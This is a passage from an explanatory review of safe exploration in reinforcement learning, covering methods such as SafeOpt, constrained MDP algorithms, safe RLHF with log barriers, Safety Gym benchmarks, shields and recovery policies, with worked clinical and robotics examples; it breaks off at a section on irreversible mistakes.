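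Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, built a conservative learner around importance sampling, which weights each past course of treatment by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The patient's responses affect both probabilities equally and cancel out, so the learner needs to know only how often each policy chooses each drug.

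Suppose the old policy chose between drugs A and B with equal probability every month, and the new one chooses A 80% of the time. A ten-month course of A alone gets a weight of $(0.8/0.5)^{10}$, or about 110, and a course of B alone gets about 0.0001. On average, the old policy gave A throughout in only one course in 1,024, but the new policy would do so in 11% of courses. A few patients can therefore dominate the estimate, and longer courses make this worse. Daoudi and colleagues cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

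Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, picks the policy with the highest upper bound on its value. It then adds up the lower bounds for this policy and all those it has already run, and runs the baseline instead if the total is below the cumulative requirement. The regret bound assumes that every policy the learner might choose overlaps enough with the ones it has already run. If the clinic has never given a drug, its records contain no information about policies that rely on that drug.

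In a small grid world, Garcelon and colleagues' episodic algorithm had lower regret than COPTIMIST, and both kept to the constraint. COPTIMIST also kept to the constraint in MountainCar, a continuous problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, while the unrestricted version of COPTIMIST violated it for a time. The theoretical confidence intervals were too wide to be useful in MountainCar, so Daoudi and colleagues capped them at a value they chose by hand, which means the proof doesn't cover that run.

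For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the value of each proposed policy, and measured uncertainty by how much the predictions differed between networks trained on different samples of the data. On two simulated running robots, Cheetah and Hopper, the learner was safe "most of the time". The networks still tended to overestimate values, so the researchers had to set a stricter limit than the one they wanted the algorithm to meet. They point out that their baselines, which they took from halfway through ordinary training, happened to collect informative data. A hospital protocol that prescribes the same drug in every case would provide much less information.

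*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) applies a similar test to systems that recommend new items. The method trains a policy on one part of the logged data and uses the other part to check whether a lower bound on the policy's value meets a safety threshold. If it doesn't, the method trains again and keeps the policy closer to the old one.

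## How can a learner respect a safety limit it does not know in advance?

The baseline methods measure a learner's performance by its total reward, but many safety requirements concern something else. A clinic may have to keep its patients' temperature below 39 °C, or the level of a toxic by-product in their blood below a set amount, however well the treatment works. A new drug with a 70% recovery rate would satisfy the conservative constraint even if it damaged the livers of the patients it cured. The designer can usually state such a limit, but nobody knows in advance which actions break it.

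Many methods for this problem are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. The learner keeps separate confidence bounds for the two. It allows an action only if it would meet the safety limit even on the least favourable estimate that fits the data, and among the allowed actions it prefers those that might earn the highest reward. The clinic would stay with its standard treatment if it were pessimistic about both, and optimism about both would lead it to try a drug because the drug might be harmless.

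Conservative UCB combines the two kinds of estimate in a similar way, but a safety limit usually has to hold for each action or patient separately, so the learner can't use earlier safe actions to offset a risky one.

### Growing a safe set from a known starting point

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). The original version applies the safety limit to the same quantity the learner is trying to maximise, such as a patient's comfort during nerve stimulation. Later versions add separate safety measurements.

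Suppose the clinic is choosing the dose of a drug, and each dose has a safety score that must be at least 0. SafeOpt assumes that similar doses have similar scores, because otherwise an untested dose could have any score. It models the unknown scores with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. After each measurement, curves that fit the data badly become less probable. For every dose, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from tested doses. The confidence bounds lie a chosen number of standard deviations above and below the mean.

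SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how steeply the score can change. If two doses are a distance $d$ apart, their scores differ by at most $Ld$. Finally, it needs at least one dose that the clinic already knows to be safe. From a certified dose $x'$, SafeOpt certifies any other dose $x$ for which

$$\ell(x') - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $\ell(x')$ is the lower confidence bound at $x'$ and $h$ is the limit. The certified doses form the safe set. If a dose of 1.0 has a lower bound 0.5 above the limit and $L = 2$, the rule certifies every dose within 0.5/2 = 0.25 of it, from 0.75 to 1.25.

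In each round SafeOpt does the following:

1. It updates the confidence bounds and the safe set.
2. It lists the certified doses that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every certified dose's lower bound.
3. It lists the "expanders", certified doses that would certify at least one new dose if their score were as high as their upper bound.
4. It tests whichever dose on the two lists has the widest confidence interval.

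Suppose the true score falls by 1 for each unit of dose above 1.0, so that doses above 1.5 are unsafe. If the clinic could measure scores exactly, it could certify doses up to 1.25, where the margin is 0.25, then up to 1.375, then up to 1.4375. Each step is half as long as the last, so the clinic gets closer to 1.5 but never reaches it. If it can learn scores only to within 0.1, it never gets past 1.4.

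The expanders matter because a learner that looks only for high reward can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified option with the highest upper bound, using 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. The simpler rule sometimes failed to test poor-looking options at the edge of the safe set, and so never found the better ones beyond them. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable option on average. Both rules very rarely tested an unsafe option, while an optimistic learner with no safety check tested a number of them.

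### Why a better region can stay out of reach

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt tests only options that meet the limit and, after a finite number of rounds, finds one within a chosen tolerance of the best option it could have reached safely from its starting point. That option may be much worse than the best safe option overall.

Suppose settings between 0.5 and 1.5 on some machine are safe, settings between 1.5 and 3 are dangerous, and settings between 3 and 4 are safe again and work better. From a setting with a margin of $m$, the learner can certify everything within $m/L$ as safe. If $L$ is correct, all of those settings are safe, so neither a single step nor a chain of steps can jump over the dangerous ones. The learner can reach the better region only if somebody already knows a safe setting there and lets it start again from that setting.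 Even a safe corridor between two regions doesn't help if its margin is smaller than the learner's measurement error.

### When the learner has to travel

SafeOpt can test any certified option next, whatever it tested last. A rover on rough ground, however, has to drive to each place it measures and may not be able to drive out again. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapts SafeOpt to such problems with an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP.

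The algorithm adds a state to its safe set only if the Lipschitz rule certifies the state as safe, the rover can reach it in one move from the current set, and the rover can return to that set through certified states. The algorithm must know exactly where each move leads, and only the rewards and safety scores are unknown. The rover stays out of traps as long as that knowledge of the moves is correct.

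The rover first explores only to learn about safety. It drives to the place with the widest confidence interval along the edge of the safe set, where the next state might also be safe. Once the uncertainty inside the set falls below a chosen level, the rover switches to collecting reward, planning with upper confidence bounds on reward and never leaving the safe set.

Murali and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe state. They also bounded how much less reward its final policy earns than the best policy that stays in the safe region. With the settings from their tests, this bound is at least 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100.

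The main advantage of CoLSafe-MDP is that it updates faster than a Gaussian process, whose update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP estimates each state's score as a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed distance $\lambda$. A new measurement changes only the running totals for the few states within that distance, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has. The drawback is that scores may differ by up to $L\lambda$ within that distance, so the confidence interval can never be narrower than $\pm L\lambda$.

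Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a 40 × 40-cell map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier Gaussian-process method. CoLSafe-MDP entered no unsafe states, and the earlier method entered one. The reported safe set was nearly three times as large as the earlier method's, but this comparison is doubtful because the reported number of safe states exceeds the number of cells on the map. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps. On a real rover, the extra driving could outweigh the savings in computing time.

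### The model and the safe region limit each other

A real rover's wheels slip, so it may not know exactly where a move will take it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, studied learners that are unsure what their actions will do. For each state and action, the learner's model lists every next state that is still possible. An action is in the "feasible zone" if the current state and every possible next state respect the limit, and each of those next states has at least one action that is also in the zone.

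A vague model allows many possible next states, so few actions qualify as safe. The learner can therefore collect data only in a small area, which leaves the model vague everywhere else. To make progress, the learner must use data from inside that area to rule out possibilities outside it. Yang, Zheng and Li proved that this requires some assumption of continuity. They again use a Lipschitz constant, which here means that similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states.

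The algorithm finds the largest zone that the current model supports, collects data throughout it, and deletes from the model the next states that the data and $L$ rule out. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. At this point, called an equilibrium, the learner can't safely go any further without new knowledge.

In one test the learner controlled the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The true value of $L$ was 1.73.

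| Assumed $L$ | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating $L$ by 16% therefore stopped nearly all exploration. The drop was probably so sharp because positions and speeds in this test were whole numbers. After one observation, a neighbouring action has nine possible next states if $L$ is set to 1.90 and thirteen if it is set to 2.00.

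The learner's starting knowledge mattered just as much. A learner that began with an exact model of the area within two units of the centre reached the whole zone, but one whose exact model extended only one unit reached 0.44% of it. The learner stayed safe but learned almost nothing when its assumptions were slightly too cautious or its starting region was slightly too small.

### Limits on the total cost of an episode

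Side effects often build up over a course of treatment, so a check on each dose can miss them. A constrained MDP scores such harm separately from reward and limits the expected total over an episode. Suppose each month's side effects score between 0 and 1 point, a course lasts ten months, and the expected total must be at most 2 points.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave two algorithms for this problem in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. The first, OptPess-LP, needs to start from a known policy that is strictly safe, meaning its expected cost is below the limit. Suppose that policy is to give the standard drug, which has an expected cost of 1. To account for uncertainty, the learner adds a bonus to its reward estimates and a margin to its cost estimates. At first the margin is so large that even the standard drug's estimated cost exceeds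 the limit.

The learner therefore gives the standard drug until its pessimistic cost estimate falls below 1.5, halfway between the drug's true cost and the limit. Policies close to the standard drug then also have pessimistic cost estimates below the limit, and the learner picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. If the standard drug's true cost were exactly at the limit of 2, its pessimistic estimate would stay above the limit and the learner could never certify any policy as safe.

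Pessimism about cost can undermine optimism about reward, because the best policy may not have passed the test yet. Liu and colleagues therefore increase the reward bonus, and they increase it more when there is less room below the limit. With the larger bonus, some mixture of the best policy and the standard drug passes the test and has an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward.

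With high probability, OptPess-LP never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, and its regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes. But the starting phase can be very long. For ten patient conditions and four drugs, the theorem's upper bound on this phase is about 40 million courses of the standard drug, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is four times as large if the room below the limit is 0.5 instead of 1. This may help explain why OptPess-LP used only the baseline policy in one of Li and colleagues' tests.

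The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for a clinic that knows some strictly safe policy exists but doesn't know which one. It penalizes side effects, raises the penalty when its estimate of them is too high, and chooses the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. It also starts with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as it learns. The learner can break the real limit early on, but the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on how many patients it treats. For earlier algorithms, the bound grew with the square root of that number.

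A bound on the total violation protects patients much less than a guarantee of zero violations. For the same clinic, the bound is about 320 million points, again ignoring constants and logarithms. That equals the excess harm from 40 million courses with the worst possible side effects. The total is also a net figure. If five patients receive courses with an expected cost of 4 and the next ten receive courses with an expected cost of 1, the first five patients' excess of 10 points cancels out, and the recorded violation is zero.

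OptPess-LP, like the episode-wise rule for reward, limits only an expected total. A course that causes no side effects in four patients out of five and the maximum of 10 points in the fifth has an expected total of exactly 2 points, so the clinic could give it to everyone.

### Learning from human judgments without crossing the limit

OptPess-LP keeps separate statistics for every state and action, which is impossible for a language model, whose states are pieces of text. Developers instead adjust the model's parameters a little at a time, often using people's judgments of its responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some versions maximise helpfulness subject to limits on harm, but many of these use a penalty for harm, as OptPess-PrimalDual does, so the model can exceed the limits repeatedly during training.

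Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the learner runs to respect the limits. This includes the slightly altered policies that it runs only to find out which changes help. They build on a method for constrained MDPs that Ni and Kamgarpour published in 2025, which adds a "log barrier" to the objective. If $V_r$ is the policy's expected reward and $m_i$ is its margin on limit $i$, the learner maximises

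$$V_r + \eta \sum_i \log m_i .$$

As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the learner has a growing incentive to move away from the limit. This incentive is proportional to $\eta/m_i$, which, with $\eta = 0.1$, is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

Ni and Kamgarpour's learner observes rewards and costs directly. Chen and colleagues have to work them out from yes-or-no answers, and their algorithm repeats three steps:

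1. It asks evaluators whether sample responses are acceptable and converts the share of "yes" answers into an estimated margin. Under the standard model of such answers, 60% "yes" corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The algorithm subtracts an allowance for error.
2. It changes the parameters slightly in many random directions, generates new responses, and asks which of each pair is more helpful and which is less harmful. Both responses in a pair use the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies first choose different words. This makes the comparison less noisy.
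3. It moves the parameters in the direction that improves the objective, by a step too short to reduce any margin by more than half.

A margin of 0.4 can therefore fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but no single step can take it to zero. The starting model must meet every limit with room to spare, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

The bound on the number of human judgments needed is very large. Its leading term grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many judgments. Another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters. Errors in the estimated margin are especially harmful because the algorithm divides by the margin, which magnifies them near the limit.

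Chen and colleagues tested the barrier method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only a small add-on with eight parameters. Over 300 updates, average helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and the estimated safety margin stayed positive throughout all three runs. A method that penalized harm reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies broke the limit. Its policies that stayed within the limit still averaged 2.86, so the barrier method gave up some helpfulness for safety.

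All the judgments came from simulated evaluators whose answers followed the statistical model that the algorithm assumes, so the test doesn't show what would happen if real evaluators shared a blind spot. The limit applies to an average over prompts, so a model can satisfy it and still give harmful answers to some of them.

### Who supplies the assumptions?

The probability $\delta$ in these guarantees accounts only for the chance of unrepresentative data. The guarantees no longer hold if the value of $L$ is wrong, the starting point is unsafe or the noise model is mistaken.

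Suppose the clinic assumes $L = 2$ but the safety score can fall by 4 per unit of dose. From a dose with a margin of 0.5, the rule certifies doses up to 0.25 away. At that distance the margin could be $0.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = -0.5$, putting the score below the limit. If the clinic cautiously assumes $L = 20$, the rule certifies doses only up to 0.025 away. When the available doses are 0.1 apart, the clinic needs a margin of 2 to certify the next one.

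SafeOpt's confidence bounds also require a bound on the function's "norm", which measures how large and irregular the function is compared with the curves the Gaussian process expects. The constants in the original formula are so large that, after 100 rounds with $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence bounds can easily be more than 360 standard deviations from the mean. SafeOpt would then certify almost nothing as safe.

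Practitioners therefore use two, three or four standard deviations instead. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with bounds of two standard deviations and a valid value of $L$, and 2,862 of the runs broke the limit. In a separate test with 100 functions, the same bounds failed somewhere on about 27% of data sets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. Some popular versions of SafeOpt don't use $L$ and certify an option from its own lower confidence bound, so their safety depends entirely on bounds like these.

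Newer formulas give much narrower valid bounds, but they also require the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that setting the norm bound too low leads to significant safety violations, and that engineers currently cannot derive a correct bound from what they know about a system. According to *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), all earlier applications appear to have used rules of thumb instead of a derived bound.

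Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called LoSBO, whose safety depends only on $L$ and a limit on measurement error. If the clinic measures a margin of 0.7 and its errors never exceed 0.2, the true margin is at least 0.5, and with $L = 2$ the clinic can again certify doses within 0.25. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified dose to test, so a poor model slows learning but doesn't make it unsafe. If $L$ and the error limit are both valid, every dose the algorithm tests is certain to be safe, rather than just very likely to be.

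Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers often know from physics or detailed simulations how fast a physical quantity can change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that $L$ and the noise limit are also unknown in practice, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data and has its own safety proof.

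Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating $L$ from data is partly circular, because the tests needed for the estimate must already be safe. Data from a region where the score changes slowly can't rule out a sharp drop just beyond it. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting with a high value of $L$ and lowering it until the learner makes reasonable progress, but never going below the true value. The learner's progress alone doesn't show when the value is too low, and the first clear sign could be a violation. The problem is harder for the clinic than for an engineer with a heating system, because the clinic may have no physical law that limits how fast a new drug's toxicity rises with dose.

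Chen and colleagues' barrier method partly avoids this problem. It requires an upper bound on how fast expected harm can change with the policy's parameters, which the designer can calculate for common types of policy. A small change in the parameters changes the probability of each action only slightly, and the harm per step lies between 0 and 1, so the expected total can't change much. This works because the method limits only expected harm. The method also assumes that when the policy is near one or more safety limits, some change to the policy will move it away from all of them at once, which the designer can't easily check.

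The noise assumptions can fail too. If the clinic assumes its errors are at most 0.2 but they occasionally reach 0.5, a measured margin of 0.7 may really be 0.2, and only doses within 0.1 of the tested dose are sure to be safe.

The starting point has to come from outside the algorithm, such as from doctors' experience or an existing protocol. If it is unsafe, the first test breaks the limit, and anything the learner certifies from it may also be unsafe. Such mistakes can persist because SafeOpt's lower bounds never fall, so a certified dose stays certified. As with a drifting baseline, old measurements also become misleading if a patient grows more sensitive to the drug during treatment.

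## How well do these methods work with neural networks and robots?

SafeOpt relies on confidence bounds that a designer can calculate for a Gaussian process with a few inputs. A robot may produce dozens of sensor readings sixty times a second, which is too much data for a Gaussian process. Researchers therefore use neural networks to predict the effects of the robot's actions.

Instead of confidence bounds, researchers usually measure the disagreement among several networks (an ensemble), as Daoudi and colleagues did in their robot tests. Suppose five networks all predict that a car will stop about a metre short of a wall. If none of their training data came from a wet floor, all five can be wrong in the same direction on one, so their agreement there is not evidence of safety.

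The estimates are worst early in training. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHAPO* that a learner inevitably visits states it knows little about at this stage, when its networks' predictions are unreliable. With neural networks, most of the evidence about safety during learning therefore comes from experiments rather than proofs.

### Counting every violation

Before 2019, research groups tested safe exploration on different tasks and measured it in different ways. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave them a common set of simulated robot tasks. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles such as marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise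 a safe route.

Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and in the tests the expected cost per episode had to stay at or below 25. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who designed the benchmark, argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should also report the average cost per step over the whole of training. This measure counts unsafe contacts made during learning, even if the final policy is safe.

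A training cost of 0.025 per step means that the average training episode met the limit. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so this rate allows 250,000 unsafe steps. That is good enough for comparing algorithms, but not for a robot working next to people.

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and three designed to limit it. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO.

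| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The penalties brought the final policies close to the limit but eliminated most of the reward. On Doggo, PPO with a penalty earned no reward on average, although plain PPO had learned to walk. CPO recalculates its penalty at every update and is meant to keep every policy within the limit throughout training, but it failed to do so in nearly all the environments. Ray and colleagues attribute this failure to approximation errors. They also note that algorithms that discard old data must keep having accidents to keep learning from them.

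### What newer benchmarks have found

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier Safety Gym with more tasks, including running robots that must stay under a speed limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved such tasks onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. They trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps on each task, with ten runs per method. No method was best across all the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. In their main comparison, they count a method as safe if its final policy has an average cost below 25 per episode, and they report violations during training separately.

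Averages can also give a misleading ranking. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learners on a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the other in 36%, by about 6 each time, so their average excess was nearly the same. Which learner is safer depends on whether one large overrun is worse than two small ones.

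Mani and colleagues set two goals for safe exploration: a low total cost during training and few episodes with very high costs. Their method looks for a similar policy that performs worse than the current one, works out how that policy should change, and applies the same change to the current policy. This gives rare unsafe actions more weight in each update. In simulation, the method reduced both total failures and the number of very high-cost episodes.

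### The main practical devices

The adjustable penalty works much as it does in OptPess-PrimalDual. It rises when the learner exceeds its limit, so the correction comes only after some harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this method as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. But *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to stay safe because they oscillated around the limit.

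Penalties also need tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tried several cost limits and several speeds for adjusting the penalty, then kept the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. On a real robot, the rejected combinations would have done their damage during tuning.

A safety critic is a network that predicts how much harm will follow an action. It learns from examples of harm, so it is least reliable when the learner has had few accidents. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports this pattern in Safety Gym, where a learner using a related method committed a few safety violations early in training.

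A shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. With a correct model of the environment, a shield can work from the first step. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared such an override with an adjustable penalty on tasks where a controller decides how long to wait between commands. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalty method had a violation rate of 35% in its best saved version and 59% in its final one, while the override had no violations, by construction. A shield with a wrong model can let dangerous actions through, and one with a very cautious model can block nearly every useful action. Approximate shields still sharply reduced or eliminated training violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

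A recovery policy takes over when the main policy gets into danger. Switching too late may leave the robot unable to recover, while switching too early stops it from learning. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that an earlier method, Recovery RL, switches too readily because it evaluates an action by what the main and recovery policies together would do next. RECREG instead estimates the chance of a violation if the robot takes the action and then follows the recovery policy.

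Goodall and Belardinelli proved that RECREG is safe with high probability in problems with a manageable number of states. If the learner has to estimate the effects of its actions from data, the guarantee requires it to visit every state-action pair many times, including the dangerous ones. With ten states, violations that show up within ten steps and a tolerance of 1%, each pair needs about 10 million visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof covers a neural version only if its learned model is accurate enough. In the Atari game Seaquest, this version earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate.

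### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues designed the SOOPER algorithm to return to a safe baseline mid-episode. The baseline is a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or recorded data.

The pessimistic cost estimate that triggers the switch is the predicted cost plus a penalty for uncertainty. The neural version measures uncertainty by how much the networks in its ensemble disagree. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 10, and the networks predict 8 more if it takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the penalty is 4, the total is 22 and the robot takes the proposed action, but if the penalty is 9, the total is 27 and the cautious policy takes over.

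SOOPER does most of its practice inside the learned model, where a crash harms nobody. An imagined run ends when the cautious policy would take over in reality, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. This favours behaviour that does better without triggering the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the learner to gather informative data. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending the imagined runs early, the learner continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

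They proved that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit on expected cost. They also bounded the total reward lost during learning, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes for sufficiently regular systems. The proofs assume that the designer knows how sharply the system's behaviour can change and how complex it can be, that the confidence ranges are valid, and that the starting policy is safe under every model initially considered plausible.

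The theorem's penalty can be very large. With seven state variables, noise of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99, and values of 1 for the cost scale and 2 for the width of the confidence range, it is about 7,200 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 72 to the estimated cost of a single step, so the cautious policy would almost always be in control. Wendl and colleagues tried several penalties in a cart-pole test. With larger penalties, the learner stayed within the limit more reliably but earned less reward.

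Their main tests used five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a Safety Gym task and a race car. They trained the cautious policy under altered physics, such as different friction or motor strength, and then let each algorithm learn under the true physics. The comparison methods were SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and CRPO and a primal-dual method, which limit unsafe behavior but don't guarantee safety during learning. A further comparison added a log-barrier method. All the methods started from the same cautious policy.

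SOOPER met the limit throughout training on every task. On each task, its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full action range to its actions. These measurements are mostly averages over 128 runs at each stage of training, so individual runs may have gone over the limit.

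The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little cost. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five repetitions, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. A second test, which started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, also improved the reward without exceeding the limit.

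### Requiring safety in every sampled model

The SBSRL algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of models that could each describe the real system. It accepts a policy only if the policy meets the safety constraint in every model, with a small margin, and it uses no separate penalty for uncertainty.

Suppose the limit is 15 and five models predict costs of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 17 for a route. The average is 10.2, so a learner that used only the average would take the route. SBSRL would reject it because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the limit.

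SBSRL considers the accepted policies that would visit enough uncertain situations and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the most rewarding accepted policy already visits enough of them, SBSRL does no extra exploring. If no accepted policy would, it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it has found.

The safety proof applies to Gaussian processes. If the algorithm draws enough models, at least one is probably very close to reality, and a policy that is safe in all of them is then safe in the real system. For $d$ state variables, the number of models $M$ must satisfy

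$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\right)},$$

where $B$ limits how far reality can differ from the initial model and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required match becomes closer. Even if $\phi(\zeta)$ were zero, seven state variables with $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would require about 3.6 million models. Vignola and colleagues also proved that SBSRL finishes in a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy, compared with the policies it could reach through a continuous series of safe ones. As with SafeOpt, a better policy can remain out of reach behind a dangerous region.

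Their Gaussian-process tests used 30 models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over five repetitions, SBSRL never exceeded the limit. Errors count as negative reward on both tasks, and its final rewards of about −185 and −275 were close to the best achievable. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that explores for several episodes before pursuing reward. The main tests drew a fresh sample at every step instead of keeping whole models. This is quicker to compute, but Vignola and colleagues say their proof does not cover this method.

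The neural version uses only five networks, and Vignola and colleagues state that it "does not inherit the GP theorems". Nothing guarantees that one of the five is close to reality. They tested it on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each, against SOOPER, MBPO (which takes no special precautions), and a version of SBSRL that used only the networks' average cost prediction. SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every episode and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed within it. MBPO broke the limit on some tasks.

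On a real race car, SBSRL began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes each, it improved on that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. Even if all 225 episodes stayed within the limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. The evidence for the two methods is not fully independent, because the research teams overlap and the second car experiment followed the set-up of the first.

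### Could the robot learn in simulation instead?

If a robot could finish learning in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, it wouldn't need safe exploration in the real world. Most of reinforcement learning's early successes came from simulators, and Tomilin and colleagues note that some policies trained this way transfer to physical robots. For methods that need a lot of data, only simulation is practical. At the race car's 60 steps per second, the 500 million steps of a CRAX training run would take about 96 days of continuous driving.

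Ray and colleagues replied in 2019 that many problems have no simulator good enough to learn from, especially those that involve people or very complex systems. Even a small race car is hard to simulate well. In one of Wendl and colleagues' simulated tests, the car learned its cautious policy in a model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, then was tested in a more detailed one. On the real car, further learning roughly doubled the reward of the policy from the simulator. Some of that gain probably came from correcting the simulator's errors, and some from relaxing a deliberately cautious policy.

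A simulator can still supply the safe starting policy if the designer knows how wrong it might be. Suppose it predicts a car needs 1.0 metre to stop, and the designer is sure the error is at most 0.3 metres. A policy that always leaves 1.3 metres is then safe. But if the car needs 1.6 metres on a wet floor, it will hit the obstacle even though the policy passed every check. Wendl and colleagues trained most of their cautious policies by varying the simulator's physical settings and penalising actions whose predicted results differed between the variants. This protects only against errors in the settings that the designer thought to vary.

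A simulator can also simply restart after a crash. Both car experiments returned the car to its starting position before each learning episode, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that such manual resets are difficult in practice. Neither method's guarantee covers a robot that has to keep learning without being reset after a mistake.

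## What can a learner do when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A learner that nobody can reset has to avoid irreparable mistakes altogether. An exploration budget doesn't help it do so, because budgeting for losses only makes sense if later gains can make up for them. If an experiment kills a patient, extra recoveries among later patients don't undo that death.

Trial and error can't identify a fatal action in time, because the learner discovers the danger only by taking the action. A robot that cannot survive a serious crash will have no serious crashes on its record for as long as it runs, however dangerously it drives. The learner has to get the warning another way, perhaps from what it can observe at a distance or from a mentor, a trusted person or policy that it can ask what to do.

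### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets a learner explore only in ways that leave it able to return. The paper compares such a learner to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift.

The learner has a home state, and somebody may recall it there at a random time. A policy is "$\delta$-safe" if some return policy would then bring the learner home with probability at least $\delta$. This probability accounts for both chance and the learner's uncertainty about its environment.

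Simpler definitions turn out not to work:

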